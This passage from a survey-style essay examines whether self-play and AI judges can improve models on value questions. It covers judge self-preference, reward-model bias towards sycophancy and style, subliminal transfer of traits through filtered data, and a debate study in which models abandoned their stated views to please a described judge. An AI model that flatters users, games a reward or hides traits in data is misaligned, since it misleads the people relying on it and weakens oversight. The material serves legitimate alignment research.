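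Bias is measured by comparing how different judges rank the same answers, because a model that ranks its own answers highly may be agreeing with the other judges. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing answers, but the whole panel also ranked them first, and its bias was only 0.97. Qwen3.8-27B ranked its own above just 18.8%, yet still higher than the outside judges did. Doctors had not finished their blind review when the paper came out, so these figures measure disagreement between judges and don't establish which judges were right.

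Using a different model from the same family as the judge doesn't remove the problem. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), no judge assessed its own output, but judges from four families still supported answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than the other judges did. The effect remained after controlling for blind human verdicts. Text from a judge's own family was also about twice as predictable to it, per token, and controlling for this reduced the measured effect by 61%, so judges seem to give higher marks to familiar text.

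*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with an experiment that used no prose. Ten models each picked 20 story ingredients from a fixed list of 200. When the models judged these selections without being told who had made them, they showed no general preference for their own, after the researchers adjusted for the selections' quality and the judges' strictness and excluded two judges whose marks barely varied. But selections labelled as the judge's own averaged about 4.9 out of seven, while those labelled as another language model's averaged about 4.5, regardless of who had made them.

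### Style in reward models

A separately trained reward model has no writing of its own to favour, but it can have a taste for particular models' styles. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on 4,800 replies to real users' prompts. They used ten language models to measure style. For each reply *y* to a prompt *x* they calculated

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y|x) - \operatorname{median}_{k\neq m}\, s_k(y|x)$$

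where *s<sub>m</sub>* is the log-probability that model *m* gives the reply, divided by the reply's length. A high value means that the reply is more typical of model *m* than of the others. They then checked whether such replies earned higher or lower rewards.

The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, which corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in how the replies ranked. For individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in either direction, or 4% to 16% of the variation. These correlations are modest, and they don't prove unfairness on their own, because a style can go together with real quality. But training reinforces whatever earns reward. A policy whose natural style the reward model scores higher starts with an advantage, and exaggerating that style may raise its score without improving its advice.

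The same reward models also favoured answers that agreed with the user. On questions where they ranked the right answer first when no user had suggested one, they scored a user's wrong suggestion higher 24% to 63% of the time. Simple corrections that worked for length and answer position failed for agreement, because the part of the network's activity that tracked agreement also carried useful information.

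### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers who suspect a shared bias might filter the training data for it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that this can fail, and named the effect *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction to love, say, wolves, and then continues lists of three-digit numbers.
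2. A filter discards every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. A "student", a fresh copy of the same model without the instruction, trains on 10,000 of these lists.
4. The researchers ask the student about its favourite animal.

In the researchers' most successful run with the model's default instructions, the share of answers naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. When they removed those instructions before asking, the share was only 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of a small add-on, so they called it a fragile artefact.

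Cloud and colleagues gave a theoretical reason for the effect, which a simplified case makes clear. Suppose that earlier training moved the teacher's weights a small distance *d* from a starting point it shares with the student. Its outputs then change by about *Jd*, where the matrix *J* records how outputs respond to weights. A student that learns to match those outputs by squared error first moves in the direction *J*<sup>⊤</sup>*Jd*. The overlap with the teacher's own move is

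$$d^{\top}J^{\top}J\,d = \lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the student moves towards the teacher, or not at all, whatever the outputs are about. The argument needs a shared starting point. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, likewise explain the effect by a shift in the network's internal activity that is largely specific to one model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, measured how much the shared starting point matters, using small models with 160 million parameters. A run counts in the first column if the student's preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student:

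| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median gain in those runs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer between different models occurred but was usually tiny. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect when they trained all of a model's weights, so it isn't limited to add-on weights.

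Self-play normally uses the arrangement in the first row. When a model trains on unselected samples of its own output, there is no difference between the model producing the data and the model learning from it, so there is nothing to pass on. The risk arises when the data come from an altered copy, such as one trained for several rounds on a flawed reward. Training an earlier version on that copy's filtered output could bring the flaw back.

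A judge's verdicts can also pass on its traits. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral student write the replies and a biased judge only choose between them. The student still picked up the judge's trait, which grew stronger over repeated rounds. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) started with ordinary preference data and kept the pairs in which telling a model to be sycophantic most increased its leaning towards the preferred reply. DPO on those pairs increased sycophancy, and here the effect did carry over to different models. Someone checking such data pair by pair might find nothing wrong with it.

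Testing for the teacher's trait is not enough either. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), preferences for related cities, animals or colours rose together, and a related preference often rose more than the one the teacher had.

### Are there stable preferences to entrench?

A model can only entrench preferences that it has in some stable form. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for them by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes and fitting each outcome *o* with an average utility μ<sub>o</sub> and a spread σ<sub>o</sub>. The fitted chance of choosing *x* over *y* is

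$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Larger models chose more consistently, with fewer circular preferences, and the formula predicted their choices better. Some of the fitted preferences were disturbing, such as valuing lives in some countries above lives in others.

Critics doubt that such choices reveal settled values. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' apparent cultural preferences changed with small differences in how the questions were presented. A forced choice also cannot record indifference. If a model always picks the first option, averaging over both orders gives 50%, the same result as a considered tie.

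Developers could still use the method to compare a model before and after self-play, by asking it the same questions in many wordings each time. If the model's chance of choosing one outcome over another rose from 60% to 98%, the utility gap between them would have grown about eightfold relative to the spread. That would show that the preference had hardened, but developers couldn't tell from the choices alone whether the hardening was justified.

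### When people learn from the model

People who use a model may pick up its opinions, so their judgement may not be an independent check on it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which models learn beliefs from people, repeat them to users, and later train on text that those users have influenced. In the paper's mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity with help from an AI adviser that learns from them. If each side trusts the other enough, the whole group can become certain of a wrong value.

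Suppose 100 people have one observation each, and the adviser reports the average. If everyone treats that report as fresh evidence, the next report counts the same 100 observations twice. Everyone becomes more confident in the average, even though it is no more accurate than before.

Qiu, He and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models and analysed WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The diversity of ideas in the conversations dropped after new GPT versions came out, and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't establish it, because the users, or their reasons for using ChatGPT, may have changed at the same time.

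Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that when a policy and its judge adapt to each other, they often settle on shared blind spots. Human judges who have spent a year taking advice from the model could also be less independent of it than they seem.

### Blind human judgement

The most direct test is to show people replies from before and after training, without saying which is which, on cases not used in training. For the woman whose brother died, the best raters would be people who have been bereaved, ideally not recently. Raters should also see replies on topics that training didn't cover, since a habit learned on one kind of question can spread to others.

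The replies must also come from the newly trained model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, proved that testers can't use scores on a fixed set of old responses to tell whether a correction removes a bias, moves it elsewhere or goes too far, even if they know the true reward for every response. The difference appears only in what the model writes after training. In their experiment, a penalty on length made a small Llama model's answers shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with the evidence needed to rule this out. Testers therefore need to track several traits together, including ones that nobody meant to change.

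Small samples are another weakness. With 50 comparisons, a measured win rate has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and 400 comparisons reduce it to about 5. Human raters also disagree with each other. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, the two annotators whose labels they kept agreed on 66.5% of 400 pairs. If raters prefer the new replies in most comparisons, that is evidence of improvement only to the extent that they are good judges.

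### A judge from an unrelated family

An outside model costs less than a human panel and can read far more. The useful figure is the difference between the gain it measures and the gain the training judge measures. Suppose self-play raises a model's win rate over its old version by 20 points according to the training judge, but by 6 according to a judge from another family. The 14-point difference is probably due to taste or error peculiar to the training judge. Wu and colleagues used such a disagreement to detect that a model trained on PairRM's verdicts had grown long-winded because PairRM favored length.

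The remaining 6 points could be real improvement or a bias that both judges share. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places across their panel, which included models from four companies. Adding models from a fifth company might not help, since developers train on much the same text and often on each other's output.

One measure of a model's bias is the gap between its ratings of its own replies and outsiders' ratings of the same replies. This gap could also be used to test training. If it widens from round to round, the model is moving towards its own taste. A steady gap would be harder to interpret, because the outsiders may share that taste.

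### Planted errors

Researchers can also give a model a fault on purpose and see whether self-play removes it. Because they know which direction is better, they can tell whether a change made the model better or worse. Africa and Mani planted sycophancy and then applied consistency training, which made it rarer in only a quarter of runs. Similarly, Saha and colleagues stripped safety training from small models before letting a self-play loop restore it.

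The planted bias should affect both the model's replies and its judgement, because a natural bias is likely to affect both. If only the replies are biased, self-rewarding training can correct them easily, since the model's judgement is still sound. A bias that comes only from a prompt, as in the DeepMind debate experiment, is a milder test.

A sound test would plant good but unusual habits in the model as well as faults. Suppose a model starts with a rare fault, such as inventing comforting statistics, and a rare virtue, such as asking bereaved people how much they want to know. A method that pulls the model back to its most common behaviour would remove both. A test that measured only the fault would count this as an improvement, so the test should also measure whether the virtue survives.

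### Opposite starting points

The last test uses the same method to train two models that start with opposite preferences. The following numbers are invented. Model A gives bereaved people a full answer to a direct question 80% of the time, and model B does so 20% of the time. As in the earlier calculation for a self-judging model, each model imitates the reply that a judge picks from two, and *p* is the chance that the judge picks the full answer when only one of the two is full.

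When each model judges for itself, let *p* be 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, in line with their habits. With a shared judge, *p* is the same for both. The table gives the percentage of full answers:

| Judge | A: start | A: round 4 | A: round 8 | B: start | B: round 4 | B: round 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model itself | 80 | 99 | 100 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared, *p* = 0.8 | 80 | 99 | 100 | 20 | 71 | 98 |
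| Shared, *p* = 0.2 | 80 | 29 | 2 | 20 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the models move apart, as we would expect from entrenchment. Each has strengthened its initial preference, so if one reply is better, at most one model can have moved towards it.

In the other two rows, the gap between the models shrinks from 60 points to less than 2 at exactly the same speed, but both models end up at one extreme in the second row and at the opposite extreme in the third. If full answers serve bereaved people better, both models improve in the second row and become much worse in the third. Agreement between the models shows that the starting preference no longer decides the outcome, but it doesn't show that the shared judge, which decides it here instead, is right about the facts or about what is kind.

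Convergence can also mislead if both models come from the same pretrained model, because training may just wear away the planted preferences and return both to that model's original habit. To check for this, researchers could add a third copy with no planted preference and repeat the experiment on an unrelated model. They would also need to allow for the KL penalty, which can keep the models different even when they share a reward model. Suppose the reward model scores full answers 2 points higher and the penalty, with τ = 1, ties each model to its own starting point. The best policies then give full answers 97% and 65% of the time.

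### Which methods have faced which tests

Experiments on self-play and related methods have covered these tests very unevenly:

| Method | People compare replies | Judge not used in training | Planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | No | GPT-4, on MT-Bench | No |
| SPPO | No | GPT-4 Turbo | No |
| Self-rewarding models | 50 prompts, judged by the researchers | GPT-4 | No |
| Constitutional AI | Yes, crowdworkers | No | No |
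| Consistency training | No | Not the main measure | Yes, four kinds |
| Debate on mathematics | No | Answer key | By prompt only |

The outside judge in the first row, GPT-4, isn't fully independent. SPIN's training answers came from ChatGPT, a product of the same company, so part of the gain on MT-Bench may reflect a shared style. The gains on questions with known answers don't have this problem.

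None of these experiments trained models from opposite values to see where they would end up. The closest is the DeepMind comparison of generators given normal and misleading prompts, which reached similar peak accuracy. The researchers could tell that this shared result was good because they had the answers to the mathematics problems. For SPIN, the theory predicts that, under its assumptions, models starting from opposite values would both converge on the dataset's mixture of answers, whether good or bad.

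## Can self-play settle questions that have no agreed answer?

An answer key shows whether a solution to a mathematics problem is right. Before anyone can check an answer to a question about values, someone has to say what would make it right, and that depends on why people disagree about the question.

### Why people disagree

Some disagreements about values are really about facts. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it is actually in box B. A friend who hands him box B goes against his request but gives him what he wants. Similarly, two people who disagree about what to tell the woman whose brother died may differ only in their beliefs about how bereaved people cope with such news, which researchers could study. A correct verdict here fits the facts and the woman's own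 aims, and debate can help much as it does in mathematics, because a debater can point the judge to evidence.

Other disagreements would disappear if people thought for longer. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, discuss an experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements with about 5,000 CVs, randomly assigning each a white-sounding or African American-sounding name. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants deserved an interview, but most people would agree that the name shouldn't matter. The correct answer to such a question is the one people would reach after reflection, even if many of them start with a different one.

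Some disagreements remain even after people have learned the facts and reflected. Two bereaved sisters may know the same facts, understand each other's reasons and still differ over whether a friend should volunteer a painful truth. Irving and Askell expect disagreements like this to persist between individuals and between cultures. In such cases there is no reply that everyone would favour on reflection, so a "correct" reply could instead be one that both sides can accept, one that follows a rule made by people entitled to make it, or one that suits the person asking.

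Irving and Askell suggest that an AI system facing such a disagreement should look for an action that is reasonable on either view, or hold back while people deliberate. Holding back makes sense before a decision that might be catastrophic. In conversation, it often means taking a side, since a friend who avoids the subject of the hospital has already chosen one of the disputed replies. Asking the woman how much she wants to know comes closer to an action both sides could accept.

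A training loop needs a winner for every pair of answers, so it treats a lasting clash of values the same way as a mistake about medicine unless its designers separate the two.

### What an annotator's choice means

The human comparisons used to train preference models are similarly ambiguous. When an annotator picks one reply over another, developers can understand the choice as what *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls extension, evidence or authority.

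Under *extension*, annotators apply the developers' judgement to more cases than the developers have time for, and the developers can overrule an annotator who disagrees with them. OpenAI's 2022 work on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, fits this description. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they favoured annotators who agreed with them at least 75% of the time.

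Under *evidence*, annotators know something the developers don't. It may be a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or what a community thinks, such as whether a word is offensive. Developers who ignore good evidence are being irrational.

Under *authority*, the annotators' choice counts because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature", whose decisions bind even people who disagree with them. A single crowdworker doesn't have that standing. Coyne argues that a group could acquire it if the group is a random or representative sample of the public and the developers agree to be bound by its decisions.

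Each role calls for a different way of collecting judgements:

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to choose | People who judge as the developers do | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | A random, representative sample |
| A suitable question | Which reply best fits company policy? | Given what you know, is this true? | Would most people find this offensive? | Should the system be able to give this reply? |
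| What disagreement means | Error | Usually error | Part of the finding | A dispute that needs a fair procedure |

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer reply A. If one reply is in fact correct, and each of 101 annotators independently has a 60% chance of picking it, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if the 60% simply like A better, a bigger panel measures the split more precisely but doesn't make A correct.

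### What a self-play judge stands in for

A model that replaces the annotators also takes over one of these roles, even if no one has decided which. If it stands in for the developers, it is right when it gives the verdict they would give, and they can check this by reading a sample of its verdicts. If it stands in for experts, it is right when its verdicts match the facts.

If the preference model used as the judge stands in for a community, developers can compare it with a survey of that community. The training method also has to preserve the split in opinion that the preference model measures. A preference game can turn a 51% majority into a reply that the trained model gives every time, which misrepresents the community even if the preference model measured the split perfectly.

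Accuracy cannot give a judge authority, even if the judge is a model that predicts every vote of a citizens' panel. On Coyne's account, the panel's votes bind developers because of who its members are, and the model isn't a member. The panel might agree to let the model vote in its place, but it would then need a way to withdraw that consent, especially once self-play starts producing replies unlike any the panel has seen.

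Constitutional AI, in which a model judges by written principles, mixes these roles. Coyne describes the choice of principles as extension, since developers make it. The model's interpretation of them, however, draws on evidence in its pretraining text about what the words mean and how people apply them. In a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, a representative outside body chooses the principles and the model extends that body's judgement. This gives the public a real say over the text, but not over how the model applies it.

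Coyne also warns against telling the public that annotators have one role while using them in another. A company might describe its annotators as independent experts or public representatives and still discard the ones who disagree with it. The company would then seem less responsible for harmful replies, even though it had kept control. Self-play could make such a description more misleading, since a company could truthfully report that the public chose ten principles without mentioning that a model had made millions of choices between replies.

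Coyne advises matching the role to the question. Evidence suits questions with an independent standard, and evidence about a community suits questions that the community's own attitudes settle. Where reasonable people persistently disagree and no standard exists, only extension or authority is suitable. For example, Coyne would let a company choose its chatbot's tone but would seek binding public input on whether the chatbot should take sides in a political controversy. On this view, a more accurate judge can't resolve a lasting disagreement of this kind, because there is no correct answer for the judge to find.

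### A process in place of an answer key

Developers who have no agreed answers to train towards could specify a good method for reaching answers and accept its results. One candidate is Rawls's reflective equilibrium, in which people revise their principles and their judgements about cases until the two fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

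Reflective equilibrium begins with *considered judgements*, which a person makes when well informed, calm and with nothing to gain. The person looks for general principles that would explain these judgements, then revises the judgements or the principles where they conflict. *Narrow* equilibrium allows only small corrections to the initial judgements. Rawls preferred *wide* equilibrium, in which the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant findings from fields such as psychology and economics. Any judgement may change, and Rawls doubted that anyone could ever finish the process.

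Suppose someone believes that people who ask a direct question deserve a full answer. This person also thinks that a doctor was right to give a patient a frank prognosis, and that a friend was right to hold something back from a grieving sister who asked. By that principle, the doctor was right but the friend was wrong. The person could keep the principle and decide that the friend was wrong, or limit the principle to doctors and keep approving of both. Both outcomes are consistent, so both can be fixed points, and the one the person reaches may depend on which case came to mind first.

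Critics argue that the method only makes people's existing views more consistent. Richard Brandt objected that nobody had given a reason to think confident moral beliefs are credible, so even a perfectly coherent set of them could be fiction. Peter Singer argued that some moral reactions are emotional responses that evolved for circumstances that no longer exist. A 2015 experimental study supports such doubts. It found that the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgements, and that neither expertise nor time to reflect reduced the effect.

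Defenders answer that wide equilibrium can make use of these criticisms, since someone who learns that the order of cases affects moral judgement can go back and correct for it. Critics also complain that the method doesn't determine which principles to adopt. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* replies that they are assuming there is a way to choose between principles without relying on judgement, and that no such way exists. Singer thinks that a method that can accommodate every objection is close to empty.

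The defence of reflective equilibrium is stronger for people than for a model working alone. People who reflect also argue with others and live with the results of their decisions, and both can change their judgements. A model in a closed loop has only the judgements it started with. Even for people, defenders accept that someone with an unshakeable commitment to killing at random might keep it after reaching equilibrium.

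Some philosophers have proposed public versions of the method that suggest a better division of labour. In one, the philosopher works on the principles while members of the public judge particular cases. Copies of a model could take the philosopher's part by proposing principles and searching for cases where they conflict. Self-play would then produce hard questions, which it can do well, and people would answer them.

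### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky proposed a more ambitious process, *coherent extrapolated volition*, as the goal for a future superintelligent AI. It applies the idea in the story of Fred's diamond to everybody. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they wished to be, and had matured together. It would act on those wishes where they agreed.

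Three quantities limit how far the AI could rely on such an extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is. *Muddle* is how far a person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain if they got a banana and also if they didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

In this scheme, a clear and strong wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%, which could not happen in a preference game. Preventing something would also take less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky soon came to regard these rules as optional because he feared they would make the system too hard to revise. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt was supposed to fail visibly and safely.

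Extrapolated wishes have a drawback as a training target because nobody has ever observed one. Developers could tell a judge model to pick the reply that people would want on reflection, but its verdict would be a guess, and self-play would never reveal the true answer. Developers can test only guesses that stay close to people's current wishes. They can explain the facts and arguments to real people, give them time, and see whether they come to agree. Yudkowsky thought that people trying to help a friend shouldn't extrapolate beyond the point where the friend would readily agree.

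The result may also depend on where the process starts. Yudkowsky expected the AI to improve its own definition of what people want, and acknowledged that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable end points. The programmers would therefore influence the outcome even if they tried to leave everything to the public.

### Finding values or making them

Whether several stable end points are a problem depends on what moral judgements are about. Moral realists hold that some moral judgements are true whatever anyone thinks. On this view, reflection can provide evidence of moral truth but can also mislead, and if two careful people reach incompatible conclusions, at least one of them is mistaken.

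Constructivists, who are usually classed as anti-realists, hold that the process creates the values. The Wikipedia article *Reflective equilibrium* quotes a philosopher who calls a consistent moral outlook "something to be forged" from the convictions people get from their culture and history. On this view, two communities could reach different conclusions without either being wrong. Rawls left open whether there are objective moral truths and called his method a kind of psychology that doesn't presuppose them.

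A moral realist can hope that a model will reason its way to moral truths that people have missed, as models have done in mathematics. But morality has no proof checker, so the realist would need weaker evidence, such as agreement between people or models with very different histories. Agreement between two copies of one network would hardly count, because they share the same history.

For a constructivist, people create values by deciding on them, so a model that works out what people would decide has only made a prediction. People still have to make the decision, though the model may help them by pointing out consequences and contradictions. Self-play between copies of a model therefore provides neither the independent check a realist needs nor the human participation a constructivist needs.

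Irving and Askell take no position on whether some actions are good in a universal sense. They argue that, either way, nobody can currently use that sense of "good" as a target for training. They aim instead for the answers people would give if they had no biases, all the relevant knowledge and unlimited time to think, but they warn that this idea may fail when applied to real human judgement.

### Are people good enough judges?

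Irving and Askell present debate as one way to approximate that ideal, because the debaters can supply knowledge and point out biases that the judge would otherwise miss. Whether this works depends on the judge. A judge who gives up a prejudice once a debater exposes it will reach fairer verdicts than they would alone, but one who likes having a prejudice confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it, and training will make the debaters do so more often.

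Debate may therefore improve the verdicts of judges above a certain threshold of ability and worsen those of judges below it. Majority voting has a similar threshold. If each of 101 independent panellists is right 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Irving and Askell offer the threshold for debate as an intuition, and it may differ from one question to the next.

"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" (2019) called on social scientists to test how well people judge debates. People would also act as the debaters, because the language models of the time could not debate well enough. One hope was to find or train "superjudges", by analogy with the amateur "superforecasters" who predict world events better than many professionals. The experiments would need questions whose answers the experimenters knew and the judge did not, along with false answers that sounded plausible.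 They would also need debaters who were good at lying, since honest debaters might otherwise win only because the liars lacked practice.

A judge's small misunderstandings can affect a debate's outcome as much as bias can. In an informal trial on theoretical computer science, a lay judge misread the question and believed the lying debater. The honest debater did not notice the misreading and so did not correct it. In a second debate the judge could ask questions throughout, and everyone who judged it identified the honest debater.

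Irving and Askell planned to begin with checkable questions and move gradually towards values, which assumes that skill in judging carries over. That is plausible for disagreements that reflection would resolve, since spotting bad arguments helps with both kinds of question. The skill helps much less with lasting disagreements, because a person who is excellent at catching false claims may still have no special authority to decide between candour and comfort.

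### Debates about moral dilemmas

The team behind the 2026 comparison of human and model judges had earlier tried debate on subjective questions. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) collected 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with some matters of opinion such as whether advanced AI threatens humanity. They asked four models for their view of each question five times, then again in different words, and dropped every question on which any model was inconsistent, which left 145.

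The debaters were o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was the judge. None of the models was trained for the task. Each debater spoke three times, in about 200 words. In one format, both debaters wrote at the same time, and each pair debated every question twice so that each model argued both sides. In the other, one model chose a side and spoke first. The researchers also tested consultancy, in which one model argued without an opponent and the judge asked questions.

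Before choosing a side, a model read a description of the judge that the researchers had written to clash with the model's earlier view. For instance, a model that put duty above revenge would be told that the judge was a vindictive person who favoured vigilante justice. All four models often abandoned their earlier view for the side that suited the judge described, but they rarely abandoned it when they had no description. These characters appeared only in the models' prompts. The judge never played them and was told to be objective.

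The models won more often when they argued for their own earlier view, in both debate and consultancy. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. By "lying" they mean arguing against one's own belief.

Another explanation is at least as likely. Many of the dilemmas, such as whether a judge should accept a bribe or whether to cheat in an online exam, have one side that is easier to defend. Models trained by similar methods probably agree with each other, and with the model acting as judge, about these cases. A debater arguing for its own view would then usually have the stronger case, or the one the judging model already favoured. Having each model argue both sides makes the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't remove this advantage.

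The judge's consistency supports the same conclusion. In the simultaneous debates it gave 24 verdicts on each question, and on average 84.5% of them went to the same side. Because every pair of debaters swapped sides, a judge swayed only by the debaters' skill would have split its verdicts evenly. Skill had some effect, since o3 won between 61% and 80% of its debates against the other three debaters. But the side being argued mattered more, and Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role.

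When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings.

The researchers then had GPT-5-chat compare individual arguments that the same model had written for and against its own view. It rated the arguments *against* the model's view as clearer, more relevant, better supported and slightly more aggressive. Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing for something one doesn't believe may take more elaborate work, as lying does in people, though they doubt that human psychology is closely comparable. They also acknowledge that their way of measuring a model's beliefs is weak and that they used no human judges.

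### What training on such debates would reward

Debate training is meant to improve the answer a model gives before the arguing starts. Suppose a judge backs its preferred side of a moral question 85% of the time, whoever argues for it. A debater that chooses this side earns an average reward of 0.85, compared with 0.15 for the other side. Training would teach the model to give the judge's opinion as its own. An opponent might prevent this on a factual question by producing evidence that changes the judge's mind, but there may be no such evidence on a question where informed people still differ.

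Hiding the judge's identity would help only at first. The models in the experiment stuck to their views when they had no description of the judge, but a model in training can learn the judge's leanings from thousands of verdicts. Assigning sides prevents the model from choosing the popular one, but training then improves only its arguments, not its choice of answer.

Rewarding the quality of arguments instead of victory might push in yet another direction, since the debaters won more often when arguing for their own views, but GPT-5-chat preferred the arguments they wrote against those views. The experiment doesn't show which measure is the better guide to a good answer.

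Debate may be more useful for finding out what kind of disagreement a question involves. Developers could show a debate to a group of people with opposing views, then swap the debaters' sides and show a second debate to a similar group. If both groups come to agree on the same side, new facts or better reasons have probably moved them. If each group moves toward whichever side the stronger debater argues, they have been responding to rhetoric. If both groups stay divided, there is no common verdict for a model to learn. The developers would then have to choose a default and take responsibility for it, put the question to a representative panel, or train the model to ask the person it is talking to.
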